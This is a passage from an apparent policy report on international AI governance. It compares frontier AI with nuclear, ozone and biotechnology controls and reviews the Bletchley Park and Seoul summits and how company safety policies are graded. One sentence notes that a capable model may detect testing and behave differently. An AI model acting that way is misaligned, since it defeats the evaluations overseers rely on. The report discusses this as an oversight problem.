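- The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Security Summits* credits the process with recovering or eliminating more than 1,500 kilograms of material. The UK government put the amount at almost 3,000 kilograms, from 27 countries.
- The White House fact sheet speaks of enough material for over 150 weapons. A nearly identical White House text in the archive of The American Presidency Project says 130.
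- The Obama administration (2016) counted some 260 promises, three quarters of them carried out. Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) cite a later study that found more than 935, presumably because it counted the pledges more finely.
- Obama spoke of more than a dozen countries that had removed all their material. Kutchesfahani and Davenport report at least eight that did so over the course of the summits.

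Even by the lowest figures, uranium was physically removed, and three quarters is a respectable rate for promises this specific. South America, South-East Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe now have no HEU at all. How much of this the summits caused is less certain. Kutchesfahani and Davenport say that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from more than 50 to 22, but that count starts in the early 1990s. A good part of the fall came before 2010, and the United States had already been paying to remove such material for years. American officials argued in 2016 that the results would almost certainly not all have happened without the "high-level forcing effect" of a summit. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is modest and seems right, because a president who will meet Obama again in two years has a reason to ask why the uranium is still there.

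The promises were also fairly easy to keep. A country with an ageing reactor loses little by giving up the fuel, especially if another government pays for the shipping. The summits did much less about military stocks, which make up most of the world's weapons-usable material and which their owners consider essential.

Russia, which had the largest stock of HEU, did not attend the 2016 summit. Its relations with the United States had collapsed over Ukraine, and it objected to a selected group of states giving instructions to bodies such as the IAEA. The leaders who attended handed their unfinished work to five existing organisations and partnerships, including the UN and the IAEA, and a contact group of officials continued to meet. The plan was sensible, but the pressure to act had gone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that ranks countries on nuclear security, reported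 in 2020 that progress had slowed and in 2023 that conditions were getting worse in many places. It still counted 22 countries with weapons-usable material, as in 2018.

### The ozone layer: the Montreal Protocol of 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone there, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Less ozone means more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. In 1985 British scientists reported that a huge area of the ozone layer over Antarctica, later called the ozone hole, was thinning every spring.

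Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, about two months before the British scientists published their finding. According to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025), the convention recognised ozone loss as a global problem and provided a framework for research, measurements and scientific assessments. It required no cuts, but it gave negotiators a legal structure to which they could later add numerical limits.

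In Montreal on 16 September 1987, twenty-four countries and the European Community signed a protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. That was not enough to save the ozone layer. The negotiators knew they might have to revisit the limits, so they let the parties tighten them by a large majority vote for chemicals the protocol already covered. Such a vote binds every party without another round of ratification, though adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that each country must ratify. Between 1990 and 1992 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out.

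Two other provisions explain why countries joined. The first required members to stop buying the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them as well. Each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, which increased the penalty for staying out. That penalty alone would have looked like bullying to poorer countries, so the second provision gave them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund in which rich countries paid the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India, which had held back, joined soon after. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

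Panels of scientists and engineers regularly report to the members on the state of the atmosphere and the available substitutes. Hundreds of experts work on the scientific assessment, which appears every four years. The full version of the latest one is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

Countries have eliminated more than 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-destroying substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the UN weather agency WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. According to the 2022 assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

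The last two years also show that a single year's measurement can mislead. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades. WMO (2026) measured a maximum shortfall of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. In 2026 the hole was the largest in a decade, at about 27 million square kilometres (ABC Audio, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). An unusually large and persistent polar vortex, a mass of cold rotating air, enlarged it that year, so its size alone doesn't show that the treaty failed. Paul Newman, NASA's former team leader on ozone, estimated that the hole would have been 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak level of 2000. No model of AI is good enough to make that kind of comparison.

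The treaty has had failures too. After 2012 emissions of one banned CFC rose, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because measuring stations detect the gas in the air regardless of who made it or what they reported. China cracked down and the emissions fell again. Hydrofluorocarbons, which were adopted as substitutes, spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down, and 164 parties have ratified that amendment. WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

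The protocol also exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that emissions from this exempt use are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. WMO has warned that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing as the monitoring network shrinks, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

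Hoffman and colleagues found that environmental treaties had, on average, no measurable effect. For treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature that seemed to make them more effective. The Montreal Protocol on ozone included a trade ban as enforcement, so it is less of an exception to their finding than its reputation suggests.

### How far AI resembles the four cases

Researchers compared AI with genetic engineering and nuclear energy well before the AI summits. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a study in which Katja Grace found parallels between the worries at Asilomar and the worries about AI, since both concerned fairly new risks that are hard to reason about. A conference held in February 2025 for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary had AI on its agenda, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

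| | Recombinant DNA | Genome editing | Nuclear material | Ozone layer | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few laboratories at first | Many laboratories and clinics | About 50 states | Few large producers, eventually every state | Few leading developers, many who can copy them |
| Ease of checking | Fair, through visits and grant reports | Poor before a birth | Good for declared material, poor for stolen | Very good, from air samples | Fair for large sites, poor for small ones and copies |
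| Cost of restraint | Months of delay, better laboratories | Low for most patients | Low for civilian stocks | Moderate and falling | Very high, in money and perhaps military power |
| Substitutes | Weakened bacteria | Screening of embryos | Low-enriched uranium | Other chemicals | None for general ability |
| Enforcement | Loss of grants | National criminal law | Embarrassment at the next summit | Trade bans | None internationally |

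*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and is the fullest survey of the nuclear comparison. Critics say that AI, unlike a bomb, is useful throughout the economy and comes largely from private companies, and that people still disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts most of this but defends the comparison because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against designs that failed and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. These are good reasons to study the history, but they give no reason to expect the same results, which are usually what people calling for "an IAEA for AI" want.

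Frontier AI looks promising to control because so few companies lead its development. Their being private is less of an obstacle than critics suggest, since private firms also made CFCs and governments controlled them through national law. Control becomes harder once others can copy or rebuild a model. AI then becomes more like genome editing, which one determined person could do with ordinary equipment. The Asilomar rules could at first reach nearly everyone who mattered, but within about two years companies had begun to change that.

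Limits on CFCs were easy to check because any country could sample the air, without inspecting foreign factories. An AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Hatz reports a more hopeful argument by Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and concluded in 2023 that checking AI might become no harder than the cases inspectors have handled, provided that chips are monitored and the methods are developed early. Others in the review are doubtful, partly because chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation.

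The comparison with AI is weakest on what each side loses by holding back. Ukraine's uranium was a liability, and a few months' delay did the biologists little harm. A leading AI company that stops may lose its market, and a leading state may fear for its security. The better nuclear parallel is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to fix America's lead in place. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers see restraint as being in their own interest.

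Cooperation on safety alone would be less demanding, but Jeffrey Ding's history of American help with nuclear safety, also covered in Hatz's review, shows that sharing more complex safety technology required each side to reveal more and to trust the other more. A simple lock is easy to share, but sharing a method for controlling a frontier model may reveal a good deal about how the developer built the model.

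**Available substitutes.** In three of the four cases, people could keep most of what they wanted. Reactors ran on safer fuel, refrigerators used other gases, and scientists experimented with weaker bacteria. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success, along with scientific consensus and money for poorer countries, and warns that AI moves faster and has more immediate competitive effects. A company can use a narrow program instead of a general one for some jobs, such as predicting the shape of a protein, but nobody has a safe replacement for general ability. If safety research produced an equally capable model that people could reliably control, it would be like the new refrigerants, which is a strong argument for funding the research.

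The NIH could enforce its rules on gene technology by withholding grants, but frontier AI developers raise their own money. Some AI proposals are closer to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Trager and colleagues proposed an import ban, and Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to non-members. Like the Montreal Protocol, this plan combines a penalty with a reward. Critics of such clubs say they divide the world into those who have the technology and those who do not, a complaint many states also make about nuclear weapons.

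Asilomar offers a different lesson, about how to proceed when nobody knows how large the danger is. AI developers face the same problem as the biologists, because they cannot fully study a dangerous ability without building a model that has it. It is reasonable to match precautions to the estimated risk and tighten or relax them as evidence arrives, and some AI companies have borrowed this approach. But it relies on tests, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Biologists did not face this difficulty in testing whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory.

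When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had good theoretical reasons to blame CFCs for the Antarctic ozone hole, but the expedition that settled the matter announced its results two weeks later. The treaty was inadequate, but governments strengthened it within three years because it included an easy way to do so. People often cite ozone when they say that the world must agree on a danger before acting, but there was more agreement when governments strengthened the treaty in 1990 than when they signed it.

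## Convening the first AI summit: Bletchley Park, November 2023

The twelve parliamentarians had addressed their April 2023 letter to Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden, and wanted the EU-US Trade and Technology Council to draft the agenda for a world summit. When the Council met in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May, its plans for AI were modest. According to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), the ministers decided to give generative AI, which produces text and images, more weight in an existing programme on measuring AI risks. Their experts had also drawn up a list of 65 key AI terms. The statement's section on AI does not mention a summit.

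Instead, the two sides promised a voluntary code of conduct for companies. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, wanted it to be open to all like-minded countries, and officials expected a draft "within weeks", according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). They planned to present it to the G7 leaders (Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct*), who had met in Hiroshima earlier in May and announced a working group on generative AI to cover topics from copyright to disinformation (Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023)). By the end of October, the G7 had published principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The people the twelve had written to therefore took up the subject through existing forums.

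### Why Britain offered to host

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June, during a trip to Washington to meet Biden. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "dozens of leading experts" who had warned a week earlier that AI might endanger humanity in the way pandemics or nuclear weapons could. This is clearly a reference to the one-sentence statement of 30 May. The announcement mentions neither the parliamentarians' letter nor the pause letter.

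The statement probably influenced the summit's timing and its emphasis on extreme risks, but Sunak was already interested. In May he had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street, and his government had set up a £100 million taskforce on safe AI. All three company heads then signed the statement, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of their private conversations with Sunak.

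Sunak also had national reasons for hosting the summit. The announcement presents leaving the EU as an advantage because Britain could act faster alone, and it lists AI companies opening offices in London. Sunak wanted Britain to be the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit* (2023).

Six days after the summit ended, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to organise it, gave MPs another reason for holding it, recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do, so he thought governments should meet before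 the models were released.

These public documents do not connect the summit to the April letter. The letter's twelve signatories got the meeting they wanted, but it was convened by a government they had not approached, which may well have held it even if they had never written. Cabinet papers from April and May 2023 could show whether the letter influenced the decision.

### What the host decided

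Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, took charge of the preparations in August, which left them less than three months. On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

1. A shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action.
2. A process for continuing international collaboration on frontier safety.
3. Measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer.
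4. Areas for joint research, including ways to test models and new standards.
5. A demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

A summit could meet all five objectives without adopting any rules, which made it easier for governments to attend and for the host to declare success.

The agenda concentrated on the dangers of misuse, such as using AI to plan a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that this focus was not meant to play down misinformation, bias or mass automation. It said that national governments and existing bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better placed to deal with those issues.

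The organisers planned for about 100 participants, to keep the discussion small and focused. According to DIGIT, Clifford wrote that this limit meant "very tough choices about invitations". About 150 people attended. The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 27 governments besides Britain's, 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and seven international organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States.

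Inviting China was the most disputed choice among politicians. In his closing speech, Sunak recalled that some people had opposed the invitation and others had thought China would never agree to anything. He replied that a serious strategy had to start with all the leading AI powers (UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023)). The April letter had called for restraint from non-democratic countries but left the agenda to Europe and America. At Bletchley Park, Wu Zhaohui of China's science ministry spoke on the opening day, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list.

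Other leaders were slow to accept. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, wrote a week before the summit that the American vice president, Kamala Harris, had confirmed only that day and that von der Leyen still had not. With attendance still uncertain, Britain had little power to insist on demanding terms.

The companies had to be there because only they could offer access to unreleased models, but their presence also fed the suspicion that they were writing their own rules. Hemmadi (2023), in *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network*, reported from the summit that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had predicted that a few firms would control the technology if regulation held back open-source rivals. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, defended the focus on big companies as a "good first step", though he admitted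 that near-term risks were probably getting less attention.

### The letter from those left outside

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn (2023) lists Amnesty International and union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States among the signers.

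The signers thought the summit focused too much on remote existential risks when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm or getting worse loan terms because of their postcode. They argued that dealing with such problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks. They also objected that the communities and workers most affected had little say, while the corporations that built the systems were helping to shape the rules. The next day two members of the US Congress, Jacobs and Markey (2023), wrote to Harris that this work needed a much broader range of participants.

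The organisers replied that they had consulted widely. The UK government's summary of its preparations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), records 24 events, some held with partners such as the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK. Emran Mian, a senior official, told MPs that the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential risk was "massively oversold". Clifford added that one session at the summit had covered bias and social harm. It opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class.

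The guest list was a fairly good answer to the critics' objection about the summit's subject matter. It included the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work on present harms, as well as the Future of Life Institute. It also included Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which both signed the critics' letter. AI Now's director spoke to the leaders on the second day and warned them about entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

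The answer on representation is weaker, because no trade union was on the list and the consultation was mainly a way to hear British voices. The organisers did not try to find out whether the people they consulted agreed with one another, and being consulted in October did not give anyone a say in what ministers signed in November.

How much the exclusions mattered depends on what the summit was for. A union has little to add to a technical discussion of whether a model can help design a virus. But the government had also introduced the summit by saying that AI would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another". The signers quoted those words back to Sunak, and their complaint seems right for a meeting on so broad a subject.

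### What the declaration contains

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. New Zealand was invited but did not endorse it until October 2024. The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They wrote that this harm might come from misuse or from difficulty keeping a system aligned with what people intend, and that nobody fully understands these capabilities. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that many of the risks cross borders and that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility"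 for safety.

China and the United States had not previously signed a joint statement of this kind. Clifford told the MPs that even the definition of frontier AI was contentious when the talks began. If rivals race partly because they disagree about the danger, a shared description of it is some progress. But signing a statement is easy, so it is weak evidence of what a government believes when it decides how much to invest.

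The promises are much softer:

- The countries will "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks and bring in more countries.
- They will identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them.
- Each will develop its own risk-based policies, and they will collaborate "as appropriate".
- They will support an international network of research on frontier safety.
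- They will keep up a global dialogue, and they "look forward to meeting again in 2024".

The countries resolved to cooperate in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", a phrase that puts a condition only on acting. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in a text of about two and a half pages. The countries only encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

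The declaration has no threshold, no limit on training and no procedure for reporting on progress. It creates no inspectorate and names no circumstances in which a developer should stop. It does not mention military AI. The only item with a date is the next meeting, so it is hard to see how anyone could detect a signatory breaking its commitments. When Dawn Butler, an MP, asked Clifford whether the declaration was binding, he said that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

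The parliamentarians had asked for preliminary governing principles. The declaration opens with the principle that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, which barely meets the request and would give little guidance on whether to release a model. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also imposed few obligations, but it gave governments a legal structure for adding limits later, whereas the declaration provided only for a series of meetings.

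According to Clifford, the organisers would have been content in the summer just to get AI safety onto the international agenda, and by that standard they did well. But the countries promised very little compared with the problem they themselves described, which was possible catastrophe from systems nobody fully understands.

### The second day, without China

On 2 November the governments split into two groups. Ministers from all 28 countries, including China, met in a session led by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and backed the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio would lead. Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of leaders and companies to discuss testing. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU took part in the smaller meeting.

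Reporters wondered whether China had refused to join the testing plan. Clifford told MPs that there had been no disagreement, and that the organisers had always intended a session for "like-minded" countries only. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets, so each side could test its own. He added that the tests would be intrusive and involve national security staff, who work closely only with allies.

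The point about security is convincing, but the one about separate markets is less so because anyone in the world can download an open-source model once its developer publishes it. Clifford described the case against such models as one of irreversible proliferation, and called open source one of the thorniest issues left over from the summit. An agreement without China could not cover open-source models released by Chinese companies.

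The organisers invited nine companies: the seven American companies that had made safety promises to the White House earlier that year, the French company Mistral, and Elon Musk's xAI. The published statement lists ten names because Google and Google DeepMind appear separately.

Clifford said governments had two reasons to want their own tests. The first was that companies do not know enough about secret weapons research or the most serious cyber threats to check for them. The second was that competition had made long testing harder for companies. OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4 in 2022 because it had no serious competitor with a chatbot, but by late 2023 a company would lose customers with every month of testing.

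The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, sets out the agreement and qualifies almost every commitment in it. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models, and the participants thought these tests should take place both before and after release.

| Words in the statement | What a government could do without breaking them |
|---|---|
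| Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in testing | Spend nothing, and say that its circumstances did not allow it |
| Evaluations "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks" | Pass no law, and test only if the developer agrees |
| Working with other governments "as appropriate" | Work alone |
| Sharing results where this can be done "safely, securely and appropriately" | Keep every result secret |
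| Developing shared standards "in due course" | Postpone them indefinitely |

A bigger gap is that no company promises in the statement to hand over a model. The companies joined the governments in recognising "the importance" of collaborating on tests, and they accepted that developers have a responsibility to do their own safety testing. The chair's summary is firmer. In it, the UK government reports that the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to provide access. But these are the host's accounts, and a company accused of breaking its word could fairly reply that it had never put its name to them.

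The participants also did not specify what would happen after a bad test result. If a government tester found that a model could help someone build a weapon, the statement would not oblige the company to delay the release or the tester to tell anyone else. In the racing game, better testing raises the chance of spotting a danger, but there is still no penalty for going ahead. Clifford acknowledged that the parties could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

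It's also unclear how much of this was new. Three leading laboratories had already agreed that summer to let the British taskforce examine their models. The summit raised the number of companies to nine and added the backing of heads of government, which may have made it more embarrassing for a company to refuse.

Early assessments were fairly positive. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, reported limited but meaningful progress, with few details on how early access would work. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, described the declaration and the testing agreement as thin on detail but judged the summit a very good idea that the government had carried out well.

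### The ideas they put off

The chair's summary also records eight more ambitious subjects that participants agreed to take up again in South Korea and France:

- putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, along with common standards that scientists can measure
- presuming some models dangerous until their developers prove them safe, perhaps above a certain level of capability
- government testing early in training as well as around release, and tools to forecast a model's abilities before training starts
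- official limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its users
- safety tests for particular uses, with an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure
- the risks and benefits of open-source models
- interference in elections
- a fair distribution of AI's benefits, and protection from its harms

These ideas are much closer to what the letters of 2023 had demanded, such as the proof of safety that the pause letter called for. The host's summary of the Bletchley Park summit includes a line on such proposals, but that line commits nobody to them.

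The UK government, which hosted the summit, was reluctant to make AI rules legally binding. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. When MPs pointed out to Mian that the government's new legislative programme contained no AI bill, he replied that there was no evidence yet that regulators lacked the powers they needed. At the summit, by contrast, von der Leyen called for "binding principled rules" and for public authorities with powers to intervene (von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen*).

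Her side of the argument produced a law, the EU's AI Act. Its rules for general-purpose AI have applied since 2 August 2025 (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025), and they require providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The summit deserves little credit for the Act, which was already in the last stages of the legislative process when the leaders met.

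Participants at Bletchley Park discussed common international standards, an idea that companies have since revived. Altman has called for an American-led forum to set standards, and Hassabis has supported an American standards body, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The G7 has its own project. An American body would be narrower than common international standards, and other countries would have to decide whether to trust it.

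Under the proposal from Bletchley Park, a developer would have to prove to somebody else that its model was safe. A weaker form returned at Seoul in May 2024, where companies promised to set their own limits on acceptable risk. The difference became important in 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. Britain's institute tested the model and warned within a week that it could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. But the decision to hold it back was Anthropic's, and a company with looser standards could have released it.

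The Seoul promises also revived testing during training, again leaving companies to do it themselves where they thought it appropriate. Government testers would need access to models that are still changing and that a company may regard as its most valuable secret. The British institute was asking for far less access in November 2023. Clifford said it wanted to test models in the form the public would use and had not requested the full model files.

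Whether leaders would return to the rest of the list depended on the next hosts. The technology was moving too fast to wait a year, so the organisers had arranged for South Korea to hold a smaller meeting within six months. France would follow. When one of the MPs asked Clifford whether those would still be safety summits, he said that South Korea and France had accepted on that basis, but "it will be for the hosts".

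## Getting promises from companies and checking them: Seoul, May 2024 and after

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had secured. The companies promised to decide in advance which risks from their models would be intolerable, and to stop work on a model if they could not keep its risks below that limit. At Bletchley Park, the host had only described in its own words what the companies agreed to.

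The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Zhipu is Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models. They are 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, have not signed.

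### What the companies promised

The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes:

- **Managing risks (paragraphs I to V).** Each company will assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It will set thresholds for severe risks, explain its safeguards, lay out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and keep investing in all of this.
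- **Accountability (paragraph VI).** It will assign people and money to the work and keep its internal controls under review.
- **Transparency (paragraphs VII and VIII).** It will tell the public how it is carrying out the promises, apart from dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and explain what part outsiders play.

Each company also had to publish a frontier safety policy before the Paris summit of February 2025, stating which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, a model needed stronger safeguards if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon. Bengio and colleagues had asked for such "if-then commitments" in their October 2023 appeal, so the Seoul summit delivered something close to what they requested.

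The most demanding promise, in paragraph IV, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. This resembles the pause letter, but the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The preamble also contains a loophole that allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve as long as they publish their reasons.

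According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments at Seoul also aimed to develop proposals on severe risks with companies and researchers, for discussion before the Paris summit. Each company that has since published a policy with thresholds has written those thresholds itself.

An early reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, called the promise close to the best one could hope for, but complained that it did not specifically cover models that companies use only internally. The post also noted that hardly anybody at the time read such policies closely or checked whether companies followed them. Several groups now grade the policies.

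### Who published a policy

The deadline was 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published grades for the original sixteen companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil some part of the promise.

By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies, ten from the original signers and two from companies that joined later, Magic and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that had signed but published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a policy for AI that runs on its devices.

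The original sixteen companies would score 69 per cent for publishing on the scale that analysts use for the G7. Ten would get full marks, IBM and Samsung would get half-credit, and the other four would fail. That score is below the G7's long-run average of 78 per cent, and it does not account for lateness or quality.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had such policies when they signed, so the summit did not cause those. The other seven companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) published theirs afterwards, which is good evidence that a public promise with a deadline can get companies to act. Some of them might have written one anyway, because European rules were on the way.

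### What the policies are worth

The most detailed grading is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit. They compared the twelve policies with risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (exemplary). Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18.

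The marks are low partly because the AI industry is young, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, whereas aviation had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would score 54 per cent, three times the median. That gap is harder to excuse, because at least one company had already found each of those provisions acceptable.

All the policies shared some gaps. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would tolerate, and most relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable". None promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference. By the paper's count, only three had given a board committee any substantial role in overseeing these risks, and one of those got only partial credit.

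The grading covers written policies, and a careful company may have a less detailed policy than a careless one. A company can also earn marks for having a threshold even if it is far too high. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Other graders disagree about the order. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21 per cent to 20, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 and Meta 5.

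An older set of promises makes it possible to check what companies did as well as what they wrote. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, watermarks and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) say the text gave no test for whether a company had done enough. They therefore broke it into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence that the companies had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Apple scored 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent.

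Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no proof that a company had kept its word, which does not show that the company broke it. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret, since publishing them could help thieves, and apart from one promise on public reporting, they had never agreed to publish such evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises state what evidence would count and oblige companies to publish it, perhaps in a report six months later.

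The newest grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Two companies that signed at Seoul, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still not published a safety policy more than a year after the deadline. Peng Zhang, the head of Zhipu, had meanwhile signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

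Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, which customers can adapt with their own safety controls. That is a fair point about some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the document it promised. Developers of open models have more need than others to decide their limits before release, because they can never recall a model.

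| Check | What it examined | Method | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
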